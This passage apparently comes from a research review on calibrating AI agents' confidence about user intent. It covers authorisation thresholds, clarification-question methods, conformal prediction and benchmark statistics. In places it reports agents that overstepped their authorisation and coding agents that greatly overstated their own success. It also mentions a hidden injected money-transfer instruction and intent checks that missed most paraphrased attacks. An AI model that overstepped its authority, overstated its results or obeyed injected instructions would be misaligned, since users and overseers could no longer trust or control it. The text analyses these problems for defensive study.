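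Those who report a confidence score that nobody can validate say it lets the user see the uncertainty. That is true of a rough label such as "unsure", but a figure such as 0.97 suggests a measured frequency. Bhatia and Neuman make the same complaint about scores passed between companies, which engineers tend to treat as fact.

They also want the threshold to depend mainly on how reversible the action is, and to allow for the approval fatigue that too many questions cause. Reversibility is useful because a developer can often assess it without knowing anything about the user's mind, but it isn't enough by itself. An agent cannot unsend a wrong two-line reply to a colleague, yet the reply usually does little harm, whereas shutting down a hospital's booking system could do a lot of harm before anyone reversed it. The loss $L$ in the decision rule covers both reversibility and the size of the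 damage.

In their survey *SoK*, Shi, Du and colleagues rate an action's risk by the highest of three factors, which are how irreversible the action is, how confidential the data is and how far the effects could spread. They calculate trust by multiplying factors for how reliable the information's source is, how certain the model is, how consistent its interpretations are and how safe the tools are. They then divide trust by risk. If the ratio is high, the agent acts. If it is middling, the user decides, and if it is low, the system blocks the action.

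Their worked examples show how hard it is to set the cutoffs. In one, an advertisement on a web page contains a hidden instruction to transfer money. Its source is untrustworthy, so trust is only 0.027. Risk is 1, so the ratio of trust to risk is far below the cutoff of 1.5. But trust cannot exceed 1, so no action with a risk of 1 could reach the cutoff. The user's own order to transfer money would also fail, which means the agent can never transfer money without asking, whatever the trust score.

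In the other example, a user tells her phone to buy tickets in a flash sale. Shi and colleagues rate her request as unambiguous, yet the ratio is only 0.2, because the agent taps the screen faster than a person could and may get her account frozen. That is a sensible reason to stop the agent, but it is unrelated to doubt about what she wants. Shi and colleagues also assigned the numbers in both examples instead of measuring them.

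### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some researchers give a mathematical reason why software cannot check intent. Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes, not how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Shi and colleagues make a similar argument about agents. They consider an agent instructed to simulate an arbitrary program $M$ on an input $w$ and delete the root directory only if $M$ halts. A verifier that could always predict whether such an agent will delete the directory could also predict whether $M$ halts, which no algorithm can do for all programs.

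No verifier can be right about every possible agent before it runs, but a developer may still be able to prove that one particular agent is safe. A permission check can also compare each command with a list of permitted ones when the agent proposes it. Shi and colleagues object that a harmless-looking command can set up a harmful one, so a check would have to predict the whole run. But a check that stays in place throughout the run can block the harmful command when the agent proposes it, without having to predict it.

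The theorem also applies only to exactly defined properties, such as "never deletes the root directory". Bhatia and Neuman say their claim does not depend on the theorem. Their objection would hold even for a single action by a simple agent whose developers understood it completely, because the developers would still lack a definition of what the user wanted.

Patil (2026) uses the theorem only as an analogy and claims no formal proof. The paper's system, *SentinelAgent*, is a prototype for government work that checks each handover of a subtask from one agent to another. It enforces six exact properties, for instance that no agent passes on more authority than it received. The only property Patil treats as probabilistic is whether the subtask still serves the original goal.

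One of Patil's ambiguous instructions, "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations", could describe community support or a sale of data to insurers. A check that uses only these words must give the same result in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. A probabilistic check that uses only these words must also give both cases the same score, even if it is well calibrated.

In Patil's tests, the intent check's detection rate depended heavily on its training and on the attacker's wording. The check uses a small language model to judge whether two statements contradict each other. This model caught 1.7% of malicious subtasks before extra training and 88.3% after training on 190 government examples. In a separate test with carefully paraphrased instructions, the intent check caught 3 of 23. The full system stopped all 150 attacks in the main benchmark, but so did two exact checks,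 on permitted calls and permitted outputs, without the intent check. Patil designed both the attacks and the defences, and built each type of attack so that at least one check could catch it.

### Written limits as a substitute

Nobody can directly look up what a user wants, so researchers test confidence scores against substitutes for it. The most exact substitute is a reference envelope, a written description of the actions that a request permits. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026), a conceptual paper without data, describes one for an employee who needs a new flight because a meeting has moved. The agent may rebook on its own if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. It must escalate if the trip is international, the fare rises by more than that or the traveller might need a visa. An evaluator can apply these conditions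 to any booking and get a definite answer.

Where a condition needs judgement, Armesto and Kolb use a probabilistic envelope. It contains an action $a$ if

$$\Pr[\sigma(a) \wedge \epsilon(a) \wedge \pi(a) \wedge \iota(a)] \geq \alpha(R(a)).$$

The four conditions are that the action fits the meaning of the task, rests on admissible evidence, follows a permitted method and lies within the agent's institutional authority. $R(a)$ is the action's severity, and the threshold $\alpha$ may rise but never falls as severity increases. The probability is therefore confidence that the action is authorised, which requires more than a correct reading of the request.

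A reference envelope measures agreement with a text, so it misleads when the text is incomplete. A flight can meet every condition and still land two hours from the traveller's home. Steps that are each permitted can also combine into something forbidden. Armesto and Kolb give the example of an institution that lets the same person draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not in the same workflow. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that a request is not authorised merely because it falls within the agent's standing limits.

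It also matters who writes the envelope, because if the model under test wrote it, the model could misread the request, write the misreading into the envelope and then pass the test. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), whoever starts the session declares the permitted actions and resources in advance, and the model neither infers nor changes them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends a reference that specifies permitted accesses and effects instead of one correct plan, because different plans can complete the same task.

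Test cases can leave out part of the problem. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) tests whether a check blocks 634 unauthorised calls, but it first cleans up the wording of its 100 tasks, which removes some of the ambiguity that makes confidence about intent necessary. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) starts from real cases in which agents overstepped, and its evaluators check whether the agent took the specific action that was out of bounds in the original case. This test is clear and realistic, but an agent that oversteps in a new way can pass it.

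### Annotators and simulated users

Where no text settles the matter, researchers can ask several people. For *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer-science students labelled 156 short scenarios in which an agent proposes an action, deciding whether it should act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Their agreement on whether the agent should act at all was 0.543 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Across all four choices, it was 0.437.

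People seem to agree much more when they have a policy to apply. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), three annotators with experience in security and access control judged 200 cases against a written policy and were unanimous on 186. Their agreement was 0.91 on Fleiss' kappa. The cases and annotators also differed, so the policy may not explain the whole gap. Sharing a policy doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators judged 120 conversations and found it comparatively hard to agree on whether the agent had followed the policy they were both given. They had to meet to settle, among other things, whether an agent complies if it makes a mistake but corrects it before the conversation ends.

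Annotators' labels show how informed outsiders understand a request. Disagreement among annotators marks a request as underspecified, but annotators who agree can still be wrong, because none of them knows what only the user knows. In 12 of Pochampally's scenarios, the user had not asked for the action the agent proposed. For example, one user wanted only a review of her calendar, and the agent proposed moving a meeting. In 8 of the 12, most annotators still thought the agent should act. Pochampally therefore treats the labels as an informed reference point, not as ground truth. One model's score changed by as much as 25 points depending on which annotator was the reference.

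A system can also match annotators for the wrong reasons. After looking at the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a crude rule that responds to 29 words and phrases. It matched the majority label in 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten language models in the study. Yet when two scenarios differed in one feature, such as whether the agent could undo a deletion, the rule changed its decision in only 9 of 48 pairs.

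A researcher can test an agent's confidence with a simulated user by writing down a goal, giving it to a language model that plays the user, and hiding it from the agent. The researcher then knows the right reading of the request exactly and can easily generate thousands of cases. But the researcher also decides how often each reading is right, and calibration depends on those frequencies. If the job with the closest name is the right one in 60% of simulated cases and 90% of real ones, an agent that states 0.6 is calibrated in the test but far too hesitant on the cluster. A simulated user may also have a more complete goal than a real person and explain it more consistently. If the same model plays both the user and the agent, the two may share assumptions that real users don't.

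### Confirmations and corrections from the user

Only the user can give first-hand evidence of what she meant. If the agent asks "Cancel train-7?" before acting, her answer cannot be influenced by how the action turned out. A yes is strong evidence that she authorises the cancellation, whatever she meant by her original request, but weaker evidence that the agent first read that request correctly. She may agree because the suggestion seems good enough, or because she has stopped reading the questions.

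A user may also come to believe that the agent's idea was her own. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 papers on systems that help people write, program and design, warns, citing earlier research, that this can happen to people who repeatedly accept a system's suggestions. A yes may also be too vague to answer the agent's question. When Pochampally answered agents' questions with a plain go-ahead, the reply resolved 97.5% of simple requests for permission but was much less reliable when the agent had also asked for something else.

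Confirmations are also a biased sample. An agent that asks only when its confidence is low collects no answers about the actions its confidence threshold lets it take without asking, and whether the threshold is justified depends on those actions. To check whether the user wants them, the agent would also have to ask before a random share of its high-confidence actions.

An agent can collect later corrections without interrupting anyone in advance, and they can cover every action that the user notices. A correction is fairly good evidence of a mistake, so a log of corrections may show that an agent makes many. The log can't show that an agent makes few mistakes, because silence from the user is poor evidence that an action was right. Counting corrections can also overstate the number of mistakes. Ram and colleagues describe systems that treat every correction as an error in the system's inference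 and never as a new preference. If a user has changed her mind, such a system records a mistake that the agent did not make.

### People who have not decided

A request can leave a detail open because the user knows the answer but hasn't said it, doesn't care, or hasn't formed a preference yet. Ram and colleagues call the last case indeterminate. It is worse for calibration than a wish that can't be observed, because no reading is right yet and a probability has no outcome to match. An agent's list of readings should therefore include "the user has not decided", and the sensible response to that possibility is to show the user some options.

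An agent can also be certain about what a user wants when the user hasn't committed to it. Suppose the user on the cluster writes, "I should probably cancel train-7." The agent can be 99% sure which job she means and that she is inclined to cancel it, but she hasn't decided to. Ram and colleagues follow the philosopher Michael Bratman in distinguishing desires, which a person weighs against each other, from intentions, which settle what she will do. They suggest that the agent may need to show a preview when an intention is likely but weakly held, and may be justified in acting when it is firmly held.

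Hardly any of the systems in the review made this distinction. The review covers creative tasks, where people often explore, and excludes operational control, so undecided users may be rarer among people who ask an agent to delete a file or pay a bill. When a user is undecided, the agent should rely on its confidence that the user has authorised the action, rather than its confidence in its reading of what they want. Its confidence in authorisation should be close to zero, because a passing inclination doesn't authorise a deletion.

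### How many cases a check needs

Even with an agreed definition of a right answer, rare errors require large samples. If an agent's error rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of $n$ cases without a single error is $(1-p)^n$. To conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below $p$, a developer needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \leq 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

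For $p = 0.05$, 59 correct cases in a row would be enough to support the threshold of 0.95 for stopping jobs that save their progress. Erasing results required a threshold of 0.999, so $p$ is 0.001 and $n$ is 2,995. A single error raises that number to about 4,700. An agent that meets the threshold may also fail the test by bad luck. One with a true error rate of 0.05%, half of what the threshold permits, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 cases without an error.

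Most tests in this area are much smaller. Patil's system missed none of 150 attacks, and Patil reports an upper limit of 2.5% on its miss rate, which is 25 times the 0.1% in question. Even if an agent got all 156 of Pochampally's scenarios right, that would not show that its error rate was below about 1.9%.

The cases also have to be independent. Three thousand paraphrases of 30 requests provide little more evidence than 30 cases if the agent tends to get all versions of a request right or all of them wrong.

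The labels also have to be more accurate than the agent. An agent with an error rate of 0.1% makes about three mistakes in 3,000 cases. Even the annotators in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, who agreed unusually well, changed 3 of their 200 majority labels after discussion. At that rate, 45 of 3,000 labels would change. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), the consensus of outside annotators matched only 78.9% of the researchers' labels. Errors can also enter after labeling. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that the software that loaded the reviewers' decisions reversed some of them.

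All 3,000 cases must be actions for which the agent's confidence was at least 0.999, and deletions need a separate 3,000. If the agent asked for confirmation before a random 1% of its high-confidence deletions, it would take 300,000 such deletions to collect 3,000 answers. Zhu and Wang leave whoever deploys their prototype to calibrate the thresholds, and few organisations will have that many deletions. Without them, a developer has no sound statistical basis for letting an agent erase data on its confidence alone. The agent would have to ask first, stay within written limits, or move the data somewhere the user can restore it from.

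## Experiments on recognising an unclear request

In most experiments on unclear requests, researchers start with a known goal, remove part of it, and test whether an agent notices the gap. They measure how often the agent asks for clarification when a detail is missing and when nothing is missing. In some experiments, the system first gives a numerical estimate of its uncertainty about the request.

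### Ways to put a number on the doubt

The simplest way to measure how unclear an agent finds a request is to ask it. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), the agent writes down a "request uncertainty" between 0 and 1 before it chooses each action. 0 means the request has exactly one correct interpretation, 0.5 means it leaves open at least one detail on which the user probably has a preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. At 0.5 or above, the agent must ask for clarification. The number measures how much the request leaves open, not the probability that the agent will misread it. In the same reply, the agent also states its action confidence, which is how likely it thinks the action is to bring the task closer to completion.

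A developer can instead have the model interpret the same request many times and measure how much the results vary. Suppose that ten attempts at "cancel my job" give train-7 six times, train-7b three times and eval-7 once. The shares are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The usual measure of their spread is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

which is 0 bits if all the samples agree and 1.58 bits if three readings are equally common. Here it is 1.30 bits. Matsnev rejects sampling for agents in daily use because taking $N$ samples at every step multiplies the computation by $N$. Sampling also has a blind spot. A model that picks the closest name every time produces an entropy of zero, however unclear the request is. One variant, input clarification ensembling, has the model write several clarified versions of the request and answer each of them. If the answers differ between versions, the doubt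 comes from the request. If they differ within one version, it comes from the model.

Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, judge how clear a request is from the tool call it requires instead of from its wording. A tool call has parameters, such as which job to cancel, and the tool's definition lists the values each parameter may take. A parameter scores 1 if its value is known, $1/k$ if it could be any of $k$ values, and a very small number if the possibilities are unlimited. The product of these scores measures how complete the call is. For example, a cancel command may need to know which of three jobs to cancel and whether to keep or erase the results. The request "cancel my job" specifies neither, so it scores 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

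This method can spare the user a question that the wording alone seems to require. In an example from Suri and colleagues, a user asks an agent to call "Alex from work". The address book lists two people called Alex but only one work number, so the agent can dial it without asking. One weakness of the score is that it treats all possible values as equally likely, so train-7 gets 1/3 even if its name makes it the obvious candidate. Another is that it relies on a language model to mark which parameters are unknown. If the model fills in a wrong value for an ambiguous parameter instead of marking it as unknown, the score treats that value as certain.

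### How much a question would help

The remaining method estimates how much an answer would reduce the doubt. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it:

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H_{\text{before}} - \sum_y P(y \mid q)\, H_{\text{after } y}.$$

Suppose the agent asks, "Is it a training job or an evaluation job?" There is a 90% chance that the user says "training", which rules out eval-7. The other two probabilities must then add up to 1, so train-7 rises from 0.6 to 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 and train-7b from 0.3 to 0.33. The entropy falls from 1.30 to 0.92 bits. There is a 10% chance that the user says "evaluation", which leaves only eval-7 and an entropy of 0. The average entropy after the answer, weighted by these chances, is 0.83 bits, so the question reduces entropy by an average of 0.47 bits.

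Suri and colleagues use a simpler measure, the expected rise in the probability of the most likely reading. For the same question, that probability becomes 0.67 in nine cases out of ten and 1 in the tenth. The average is 0.70, a rise of 0.10. The last column of this table gives the value of each question when the jobs save their progress, with a correct cancellation worth 10 and a wrong one −10.

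| Question | Information gain (bits) | Rise in the best reading's probability | Value before the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A training job or an evaluation job?" | 0.47 | 0.10 | 2 |
| "Do you mean train-7?" | 0.97 | 0.30 | 6 |
| "Which of the three?" | 1.30 | 0.40 | 8 |

The value is always 20 times the rise in probability, because every mistake here carries the same penalty. Information gain ranks the questions in the same order but overstates the usefulness of the weakest one. It can also recommend a pointless question. If the user only asks when her job started and the agent can list all three start times, asking "Which of the three?" has zero value but still gains 1.30 bits. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* shows that information gain equals the value of information when asking carries no penalty and the only reward is certainty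 itself.

To stop an agent from asking forever, Suri and colleagues subtract a penalty for each earlier question about the same parameter. The agent stops once the best remaining question would add less than a set fraction of the current best probability. For example, if the fraction is 0.2 and the best probability is 0.6, the agent would ask only questions that add at least 0.12. It would skip the question about training and evaluation but ask about train-7.

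### Stated uncertainty in a shop and a household

Matsnev tested stated request uncertainty on altered versions of two existing benchmarks. In WebShop the agent buys a product that fits a description, and in ALFWorld it does household chores in a text-based simulation. Matsnev removed details such as colour and material from half of the shopping orders, and either the object or its destination from half of the chores, which left requests like "put a mug somewhere". When the agent asked about one of these requests, it received the full version and carried on.

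The experiments tested five models: GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each model ran 100 tasks per method on each benchmark. In the two baselines, the agent could also ask questions but stated only one confidence number per step. ReAct+UE drops that number after each step, while Uncertainty-Aware Memory (UAM) keeps it in the agent's record of the task.

Matsnev's main measure, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that concerned an incomplete request, and recall is the share of incomplete requests that the agent asked about. The table gives averages over the five models, except in the last row, which is calculated from the definition of F1 assuming exactly half of the requests are incomplete.

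| Method | F1, shopping | F1, household | Task success, all five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct+UE | 0.18 | 0.39 | 28.6% |
| UAM | 0.21 | 0.50 | 27.8% |
| Separate request uncertainty | 0.46 | 0.68 | 27.0% |
| Asking every time | 0.67 | 0.67 | not tested |

Estimating uncertainty about the request separately works clearly better than using a single confidence number. But in the shop setting this method does much worse than an agent that always asks the user to clarify, and in the household setting it does about as well.

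An agent that always asks gets a misleadingly high F1 score, because F1 ignores the cases where an agent is right not to ask. Accuracy counts them, and an agent that always asked would score 50%. The method averaged 68% accuracy in the household, so it had some ability to tell complete requests from incomplete ones. In the shop it averaged 49%, no better than chance. Results varied widely between models. In the shop, GLM-4.7 reached 72%, while GPT-5.1 asked questions on only one in ten of the incomplete orders. GPT-OSS-120B asked questions on a quarter of the incomplete orders and more than three quarters of the complete ones. This may be because detailed orders are harder to fill than vague ones. The agent can ask at any point during the task, so some questions may reflect trouble with the search.

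The same change in threshold also affected models very differently. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 in the household improved DeepSeek's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88 but cut GPT-5.1's from 0.64 to 0.07, because GPT-5.1 then asked about only 4% of the incomplete chores. A developer who switches to another model would therefore have to set the threshold again.

Matsnev also reports an expected calibration error of 0.24 to 0.66 for GPT-5.1, depending on the method and benchmark. These figures compare action confidence with task success, so they show that GPT-5.1 was badly overconfident about finishing its tasks but don't measure request uncertainty. Matsnev tested request uncertainty only as a trigger for questions, so the experiment doesn't show how often a request that the agent rates 0.2 is actually incomplete.

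Self-assessment might have caused the decline in task success from 28.6% to 27.0%. When Matsnev examined tasks that only the simpler method had completed, he found that the agent with request uncertainty often spent most of its reasoning on whether the goal was clear and little on what to do. However, the overall decline is weak evidence, because with at most 2,500 runs per method, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five if the runs were independent. The decline was larger on some of the harder tasks. On REAL, which uses copies of real websites, GPT-5.1's success rate fell from 32.1% with ReAct+UE to 19.2% with request uncertainty.

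### Tool calls with hidden details

Suri and colleagues built their benchmark, ClarifyBench, partly from successful tool calls in a document-editing system. They hid up to three arguments from each call and had GPT-4o write five requests that left those details out, then a human annotator picked the best one. Adding tasks from an existing benchmark brought the total to 716 cases involving documents, vehicles, shares, travel and files. Of these, 213 are ambiguous, and some others ask for something impossible. Each case includes the correct tool call, so the evaluator can compare it with what the agent did.

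SAGE-Agent had 7–39% higher coverage on the ambiguous tasks than the alternatives, which used strong prompts or other measures of uncertainty. It also asked 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions. These results are better evidence of usefulness than detection alone because they include both the outcome and the burden on the user. However, the benchmark suits the method, because its ambiguity consists of missing arguments, which are exactly what the agent scores. A request such as "tidy up my old jobs" is unclear in a different way. The user may want the agent to archive, delete or just list the jobs, and the agent has to think of these possibilities before it can score any parameter.

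Suri and colleagues also used their uncertainty score as a reward in training. On When2Call, a test of when a model should call a tool, accuracy rose from 36.5% to 65.2% for a model with 3 billion parameters and from 36.7% to 62.9% for one with 7 billion.

### Training a separate model to ask

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, the clarifier, to ask questions on an agent's behalf. They tested it on τ-Bench, where an agent serves simulated customers of a shop and an airline. The agent starts from a vague version of the customer's goal. After each tool call, the clarifier either asks the customer a question or stays silent.

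Exact information gain would require a probability for every possible goal and answer. Deng and colleagues avoid this by using the written goal $G^*$, which they know. They measure how probable the clarifier's underlying model finds the text of that goal before and after the exchange:

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\Bigl[\log P(G^* \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G^* \mid x)\Bigr],$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $Q$ the question, $A$ the answer and $L$ the length of the goal in tokens, the word fragments that the model processes. Staying silent earns zero, so a question pays off only if the answer makes the true goal more probable.

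The clarifier has 1.7 billion parameters and learned from 500 shop conversations. Deng and colleagues combined it with five agents and tested each pair on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. Average success was 23.6% without a clarifier, 23.0% with an untrained clarifier of 8 billion parameters, and 27.3% with the trained one. The trained clarifier asked 1.2 questions per task and the untrained one 2.6, so asking more did not help. These averages give the shop and the airline equal weight. Counting every task equally reduces the trained clarifier's gain from 3.7 percentage points to about 2.6.

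One agent, Qwen3-8B, completed 15.4% of tasks with vague goals, 17.8% with the trained clarifier and 18.0% when it received the full goal at the start. The clarifier produced nearly all the improvement that the full goal did, but the agent failed more than four fifths of the tasks even with the full goal. Its success rate is therefore a poor measure of how well it understands requests.

The form of the reward mattered in the same comparison. When the reward was instead a language model's grade of the questions' quality, the success rate stayed at 18.3% on the shop tasks but fell from 17.3% to 8.0% on the airline tasks. Evidently, questions the grader rated highly did not always obtain useful information.

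In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained models for question answering with a method they call CIGAsk. One of their examples is the question "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" about a table with figures for both 2018 and 2019. A prompted model asked for "more context", received the same question again and gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

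CIGAsk rewards the content of a question and the decision to ask separately. For the content, it compares how probable a frozen copy of the model finds the correct answer with and without the user's reply. For the decision, the model earns 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous query, loses 0.3 if it fails to, and also loses 0.3 if it asks about a clear one. Answering a clear query directly earns no bonus. These are the results on 1,952 questions about financial tables:

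| Model with 7 billion parameters | Asked about ambiguous queries | Asked about clear queries | Answer score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to answer directly | 0% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Told to ask first every time | 100% | 100% | 0.18 |
| Free to choose (ReAct) | 33% | 41% | 0.48 |
| CIGAsk without the reward for deciding | 17% | 4% | 0.74 |
| CIGAsk without the reward for content | 76% | 17% | 0.74 |
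| CIGAsk | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |

The untrained model that was free to choose asked more often about clear queries than about ambiguous ones, so prompting did not enable it to judge when to ask, but training did. However, only about 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 queries, CIGAsk would ask about roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about 60% of its questions would be unnecessary. Where incomplete requests are rare, even a good detector mostly interrupts people whose requests were clear. Half of the requests in Matsnev's benchmarks are incomplete, so those benchmarks understate this problem.

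Li and colleagues ran their main experiment with a single random seed, and tested question answering rather than tool use. Their method also needs every training query to be labelled as ambiguous or not. Neither CIGAsk nor the τ-Bench clarifier gives an operator a probability to compare with a threshold. Their rewards depend on the correct answer or goal, which is available only in training, and in use each model either asks or doesn't. *CLEAT* (2026) also trains a model to predict the value of a question, using task outcomes instead of changes in belief. An operator could act on that prediction, but it would estimate the benefit of asking, not the probability that the agent has understood.

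### What the simulated user contributes

Creating unclear requests by deleting details from a known goal lets experimenters compare methods on identical requests, but it makes the requests artificial. Matsnev labels a request as incomplete if he removed something from it and as complete if he did not. But an untouched shopping order may not specify a size, and a shopper may not care about the colour that Matsnev deleted. In both cases an agent that judges the request sensibly loses points. Real users also leave out things that seem obvious to them, use names that only their team understands, or haven't yet decided what they want. Deleting a word from a finished goal produces none of these situations. Matsnev calls for tests with naturally ambiguous requests.

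The results depend just as much on how the simulated user answers. In Matsnev's tests, any question about an incomplete request brings back the whole original, so a vague question works as well as a specific one. His results therefore measure only whether an agent asks, not how good its questions are. Deng and colleagues had to train with a stricter simulated user, who reveals a detail only in reply to a specific and relevant question, because with a more generous one the clarifier could earn its reward by asking generic questions. Li and colleagues use GPT-4o to simulate a cooperative user who knows the intended meaning, and they note that they haven't tested noisy or human answers.

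Asking the user may work less well in practice than in experiments where the answers are reliable, because even a few wrong answers can make asking a bad choice before an irreversible action. None of these experiments measures how often real users answer wrongly. They do support the narrower conclusion that training and separate scores can help a system notice a missing detail. Whether a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance of having understood a real user remains untested.

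### From a number to a decision

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) examined whether a model can use a probability well once it has one. They gave Qwen3-8B a puzzle with three boxes, one containing a prize. The model can commit to a box or open one to check it, which multiplies the final reward by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The best policy is to commit when the probability of the most likely box exceeds $\gamma$, and otherwise to check that box. If the boxes were the three jobs and train-7 had a probability of 0.6, the agent would commit to train-7 when a check halves the reward ($\gamma = 0.5$) and check first when a check reduces it by a tenth ($\gamma = 0.9$).

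When the model received the probabilities and could reason before answering, it followed the best policy in 94 of 100 puzzles. When it received the probabilities but couldn't reason first, it followed that policy in only 20. Without the probabilities it did so in 23, although this comparison is partly unfair because the model can't apply a rule about probabilities it doesn't know. The model could evidently do the reasoning, so bad probability estimates may be a bigger obstacle than a bad decision rule.

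Ding and colleagues then gave the model estimated probabilities. In a quiz with 1,000 test questions, the model could answer from memory or accept a penalty to look up a source. Its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.618. They used separate questions to fit a curve that converts stated confidence into observed accuracy, which cut the error to 0.029 but raised the average reward only from 0.283 to 0.293. In a task that involved reading files of unknown format, a model trained without explicit probabilities always ran a test first, whatever the penalty for testing. Training with them made its behaviour depend on the penalty and raised the reward from 0.259 to 0.268.

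These doubts are about facts and files, not about what a user wants. A similar correction for intent would need past requests whose meanings are known.

### KnowNo and conformal prediction

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, an earlier robotics system that decides when to ask about an unclear request and comes with a mathematical guarantee. In one example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A language model lists possible actions as a multiple-choice question and gives each option a probability.

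KnowNo doesn't trust these probabilities as they stand. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any score into a set of options with a known chance of containing the right one. The designer first collects $n$ example requests with known right options and calculates $s_i = 1 - f_i$ for each, where $f_i$ is the probability that the model gave the right option. The designer then chooses an acceptable miss rate $\varepsilon$, sorts the values of $s_i$ from smallest to largest, and takes the one at position

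$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$$

as the cutoff $\hat{q}$. For a new request, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least $1 - \hat{q}$. If exactly one option remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks for help.

Suppose an agent on the cluster has 99 examples and a permitted miss rate of 10%. The cutoff is then the 90th smallest value. If the cutoff is 0.75, the agent keeps every job with a probability of at least 0.25. For "cancel my job", it keeps train-7 at 0.6 and train-7b at 0.3 and drops eval-7. It then asks which of the two remaining jobs the user means.

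The set is guaranteed to contain the right option with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. Poor probabilities lead to larger sets and more questions. For the guarantee to extend to task success, the person who helps must answer correctly, and either the right option must be on the model's list or the user must be able to reject every option.

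The guarantee is also an average over all requests. With a permitted miss rate of 10%, the set may lack the right option in about 100 of 1,000 requests. If the agent acts alone on 500 requests and those include all 100 misses, 20% of its unsupervised actions are wrong. As with ordinary calibration, a designer can treat deletions separately, but a miss rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 example deletions. With fewer, the formula for $k$ gives a position beyond the end of the list, so the agent has to keep every option and ask whenever there is more than one.

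Exchangeability is the assumption that fails most easily. It requires that the examples and the new request were equally likely to have come in any order, as if shuffled together. Suppose users named jobs after their models when the examples were collected, but a team later starts naming them by date. The closest name may then usually be the wrong one. The agent would keep using the old cutoff, and its true miss rate could be far above 10% without any visible change in its scores. New tools, new users or an update to the language model can have the same effect.

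Later work has done more to improve the scores than to remove this assumption. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) give the language model stored examples of reasoning about ambiguous instructions before it rates the options, which reduces unnecessary questions. Their guarantee still requires that new requests resemble the calibration data. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021), published before KnowNo, drops this requirement. Its method enlarges the set of options after each miss and shrinks it slightly after each hit, which keeps the long-run share of misses near the target even when the data change. But the system needs feedback after every request on whether the set contained the right option. An agent that cancels train-7 without asking usually gets no such feedback, and it may make many mistakes before the cutoff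 adjusts.

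## Experiments on whether agents' confidence matches results

Most experiments on agents' confidence measure success confidence, because a test can often show whether an agent completed a task. If misreading a request always makes the task fail, the two quantities are related by

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{right reading}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{right reading}).$$

Suppose the agent on the cluster estimates a 54% chance of success. It could be 60% sure which job the user means and 90% sure it can cancel that job properly, or 90% sure of the job and 60% sure of cancelling it, and we can't tell which from the estimate alone. If the estimate is calibrated, the agent has the right job in at least 54% of such cases, because it can't succeed with the wrong one.

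An agent's confidence that it has succeeded or will succeed at a task is only indirect evidence about what its user wants, but experiments on this confidence are the best available evidence on whether agents can report their own uncertainty at all.

### Estimates before, during and after a coding task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose solutions usually change several files. Separate copies of the same model estimated the chance of success. One copy saw only the task and the existing code, before any attempt. Others read the record of the work when it was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. Another reviewed the finished patch (the proposed change to the code), and the last was told to look for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate. None of them could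 run the code.

The table gives average estimates, with the AUROC (0.5 is chance) in brackets.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every estimate is far too high. If a company had accepted each patch that the ordinary reviewer rated at 70% or more and sent the rest to a person, it would have accepted 72% of the patches that failed. If it had used the reviewer that was told to look for bugs, it would still have accepted 45% of them.

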